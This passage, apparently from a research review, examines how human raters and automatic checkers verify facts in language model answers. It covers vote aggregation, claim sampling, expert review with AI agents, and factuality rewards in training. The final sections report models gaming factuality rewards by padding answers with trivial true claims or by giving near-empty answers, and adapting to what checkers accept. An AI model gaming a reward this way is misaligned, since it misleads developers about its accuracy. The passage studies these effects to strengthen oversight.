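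Hosking and colleagues combined four judgements per answer by taking the most common one, or the average if the vote was tied. If each crowdworker noticed a factual error 30% of the time, the combined detection rate would be only about 22%. Part of the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers may therefore come from the voting rule.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had over 6,400 people rate more than 40,000 pairs of answers. Three to five raters compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and gave a short reason. The researchers encouraged raters to check facts online and barred them from using language models.

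The team then kept only the three ratings for each pair that agreed most closely. Suppose four raters find the first answer slightly better (−1), while a fifth finds a serious error in it and rates the second answer better (2). The filter removes the fifth rating, and the published label favours the answer with the error. If there are only three raters, and two say −1 while the third says 2, the team drops the pair because the ratings are too far apart. In both cases, the careful rater's finding is left out of the reward model's training data.

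The filter is reasonable because a lone dissenter is often careless or has unusual taste, but it can't distinguish a rater who misread the task from one who checked a fact the others skipped. Wang and colleagues note that a large disagreement may mean some raters missed something important. The filter also inflates the reported agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89, because that figure covers only the labels left after the outliers were removed.

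More raters help even less if they all skip the same claims. If three people each check only the first five facts of a biography, they still cover only five facts in total, and they agree more often than people who check different ones. They also miss the later part of the answer, where errors were more common in the biographies Min and colleagues studied.

A shared preference for confident writing has a similar effect. If raters pick the more accurate of two biographies 55% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 57% of the time, and larger groups do better. If that preference lowers each rater's accuracy to 48%, a majority of three is right only 47% of the time, and each additional pair of raters lowers that figure further.

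## How can limited human time be spent best?

Adding raters helps little if they all overlook the same errors. Their time is more useful if they check the claims whose verdicts a person is most likely to change, or if a program does part of the searching for them.

### Choosing which claims to check

Huang and colleagues scored sentences in each deep research report for importance, from 5 (the report's thesis depends on it) to 1 (irrelevant or off topic), to choose about 40 for experts to check. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1. Within each level, they favoured sentences that an automatic checker had judged unsupported.

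To see what this does, take a report with 300 claims, 60 of them wrong. A checker flags 90 claims, of which 45 are wrong, and misses the other 15 errors. Someone then checks 40 claims, drawn either at random or with flagged claims three times as likely to be chosen:

| | Random sample | Sample that favours flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims in the sample | 12 | about 22 |
| Errors in the sample | 8 | about 12 |
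| Error rate in the sample (true rate 20%) | 20% | 31% |
| Chance of checking any one error that the checker missed | 13% | 8% |

The targeted sample is better for correcting the report because it contains about 50% more errors, but its error rate is a poor guide to that of the whole report. For this reason, the 27% unsupported rate among unaltered DeepFact sentences probably overstates the error rate of ordinary research reports.

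Researchers can correct the bias by weighting the claims if they know how likely each one was to enter the sample. Here, 30% of the claims are flagged. Half of those and 7% of the rest are wrong, so 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 7% gives the true error rate of 20%. But weighting can't recover the error rate of a group that never enters the sample, such as the level 1 sentences. Targeting also draws attention away from errors that the checker missed and only a person would find.

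A random sample of 40 claims estimates one report's error rate to within about 12 percentage points either way, which is rarely precise enough. Random sampling works better for measuring a model's error rate across many answers. At three minutes per claim, annotators can check 1,000 claims in 50 hours. They could check every claim in nine biographies of 115 claims each, or five random claims from each of 200 biographies. The second plan is more useful to a developer because some answers are much less accurate than others, and nine may not be typical. It estimates the model's error rate to within about 3 points, although reading 200 answers for context takes extra time.

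### Reviewing only the disputes

Huang and colleagues' experts first labelled the sentences alone, then reviewed the labels in three rounds, each with a stronger AI agent: SmolAgents, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1, and DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5. When the agent's verdict differed from the current label, the expert compared the reasons for each and changed the label if the agent's evidence was better.

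The experts' accuracy on the hidden known-answer claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% in the first review, about 86% in the second and 90.9% in the third. Together, the reviews cut the error rate from 39% to 9%. They took 34.5% of the experts' time, about half as long as the first pass.

The published shares give these counts for the first review:

| Expert's original label | Agent's verdict | Claims | Correct after review |
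|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 64 | 64 |
| correct | wrong | 23 | 19 |
| wrong | correct | 40 | 32 |
| wrong | wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent's errors misled the experts on 2.8% of the 143 claims, and the experts resisted its errors on 13.3%. The reviewed labels were more accurate than those the experts (60.8%) or the agent (72.7%) had produced separately. But most of these claims were planted errors, so the gain is weak evidence about whether reviews also lead people to reject true claims.

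Mistakes that the expert and the agent both made were never reviewed, and they made up 16 of the 28 errors left after the first round. A different agent may expose some of them later, which is a reason to use more than one agent.

Some of the improvement may have come from the experts seeing the same claims repeatedly, rather than from the agents. The strongest agent came last, when the experts had had the most practice. The study had no control group that reviewed its own labels without an agent, so it could not separate the two effects.

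One result suggests that comparing reasons helps even without growing familiarity. Huang and colleagues replaced the experts with agents that reviewed one another's verdicts. In every pairing, the verdicts after review were more accurate on the hidden claims than the reviewed agent's own. How much of the experts' 30-point gain came from comparing reasons is unknown.

The team also used the recorded decisions to work out what would have happened if experts had reviewed only some of the disputes in each round. With a random quarter, half or three quarters reviewed, the final accuracy would have been 76.2%, 85.3% or 89.5%, respectively. Reviewing half the disputes in each round achieves about four fifths of the gain from reviewing them all. A wrong label that is missed in one round can come up again in the next. If an agent disputes it every time and experts review half the disputes, the label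 has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of being reviewed at least once in three rounds. The time saved is probably less than half, because skipped disputes return.

### Letting people judge the uncertain cases

The most expensive part of that procedure was the unaided first pass. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) avoided that pass for most items by having a machine check them first. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, all of which careful raters had already labelled. The automated checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict was taken as final, and the share of runs that produced that verdict served as a measure of confidence.

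Overall, the checker was more accurate than a majority vote of crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest:

| Method | Sentences that people judge | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers only | 1,918 | 80.6% |
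| Checker only | 0 | 87.7% |
| Checker, with people for uncertain sentences | 280 | 89.3% |
| The same, with evidence supplied to the people | 280 | 91.3% |

The evidence in the last row consisted of search results and quotations that the checker had collected, without its verdict.

Raters who worked on the less certain sentences completed 14 or 15 ratings an hour. At five or six ratings per sentence, the 280 sentences take about 105 hours. When raters have the evidence, they get 67 more sentences right than the checker does, so each additional correct verdict takes about an hour and a half. Without the evidence, they get only 30 more right, at about three and a half hours each. Having people rate all 1,918 sentences would take roughly 420 hours, even at the faster pace of the first experiment, and produces worse results than the checker alone.

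The danger is that nobody reviews the checker's confident mistakes. Even the best method in the table gives about 167 sentences the wrong verdict, and about 125 of those were never judged by a person. The gain may also be slightly smaller on new material, because the team chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on these sentences.

### Evidence or explanations?

A checker can give a person the evidence it found or an explanation of its verdict. Explanations are faster to read. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to be as misleading as possible. Participants who saw ten Wikipedia passages took 2.5 minutes per claim and were right 73% of the time. Those who saw ChatGPT's explanation took one minute and were right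 74% of the time. A third group saw only the claims and was right 59% of the time.

By this measure, an hour with explanations produces 44 correct verdicts and an hour with passages 17. But ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by accepting every one without reading further. The purpose of a human check is to catch the machine's mistakes, and explanations made people worse at that:

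| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Showing people the model's arguments for and against a claim made them rely on it less, but also made them less accurate when its single explanation would have been right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT's argument in favour repeated the ranking as a fact, while its argument against correctly put him fifth. A reader with no other source has to guess which to believe. When people saw passages alongside the explanation, they took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the time saving was lost.

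These results come from a 2023 model and only 16 people per condition, but newer studies have found similar results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check details that a model had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong. People checked faster with three relevant paragraphs or a model's explanation than with the full article. Those given the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those given the article, but those given explanations missed more errors. The model had been prompted to justify each answer, right or wrong, so a checker that weighs the evidence might mislead people less. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full text may still be better for complex answers.

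Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance on their 280 uncertain sentences. Only the search results with quotations helped significantly, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, raters were less accurate than they were without assistance.

When the team later returned to the same pool of raters, even evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. Unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, which Jain and colleagues attribute to practice. But the raters had also slowed from 25 ratings an hour in the first experiment to an average of 13 in the last ones, so they may simply have checked more thoroughly. A developer who wants to know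 whether an aid still works has to keep testing it against unaided raters.

Checking facts takes time even with good tools. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used AI-supported tools to check articles based on data. They averaged 6.0 verdicts per 24.3-minute session, or about one every four minutes, including reading and choosing claims.

### Scoring accuracy automatically

Developers can also have an automatic checker score the facts during training, so that raters judge only qualities such as clarity and usefulness.

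Huang and Chen trained three small models this way. An answer counted as good if its F1 score, with 100 claims as the target for recall, was above 0.75. A sentence counted as good only if the checker found support for every claim in it. The table shows the models before and after training, on prompts that asked for as much detail as possible:

| Model | Claims per answer | Claims supported | Unsupported claims per answer (calculated) |
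|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 67 → 135 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 15 → 28 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 82 → 107 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 21 → 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 122 → 133 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 34 → 29 |

Gemma's F1 score rose from 61.7% to 86.5%, mostly because its answers got longer. The longer answers were slightly more accurate per claim, but they contained almost twice as many unsupported claims, and a person would need twice as long to check each answer.

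A stricter reward makes answers shorter instead. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave a model one point if a checker found no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of web pages, and zero otherwise. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 30 claims gets the point 21% of the time and one with 14 claims gets it 49% of the time. The model therefore scores higher on average when it leaves out claims it is likely to get wrong.

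The open model Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly by losing incorrect claims, which fell from about 21 to 5. The number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). Across two sets of long answers, the share of incorrect claims dropped from 61.9% to 37.5%.

A model can exploit both kinds of reward. When Chen and colleagues used VeriScore's graded score instead, the error rate fell nearly as far, to 40.6%, but the model padded its answers with irrelevant or trivial true statements. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the model wrote short answers that said almost nothing if the training did too little to keep it close to its original behaviour. That reward also gives full marks to a false statement that the web pages don't address.

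An accuracy score can't replace preference data. When Huang and Chen left general preference data out of training, the model often repeated itself, and its precision fell to 65.7%. Conversely, Chen and colleagues found that rewarding only general quality, as scored by a language model, raised the error rate from 61.9% to 65.4%.

Language models also did the fact-checking in both evaluations, so some of the reported gains may come from adapting to what such checkers accept. Human labels are still needed to find out whether they do. Jung and colleagues had their two doctors label health facts for this purpose, which took roughly 50 hours in total. An automatic judge, GPT-5.4 mini, then agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other (70% versus 69% for facts checked against a full review, and 85% versus 83% for the simpler task). The team chose this judge and its instructions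 after trying several combinations on the same labels, so agreement on new facts may be a little lower.

Validating the checker before training doesn't show whether its score remains reliable afterwards. Training favours whatever the checker accepts, including errors it misses, so the trained model may produce more of those errors. Annotators therefore need to label a fresh random sample of the trained model's claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. Labelling 200 claims at three minutes each takes ten hours and gives the error rate to within about 6 percentage points.
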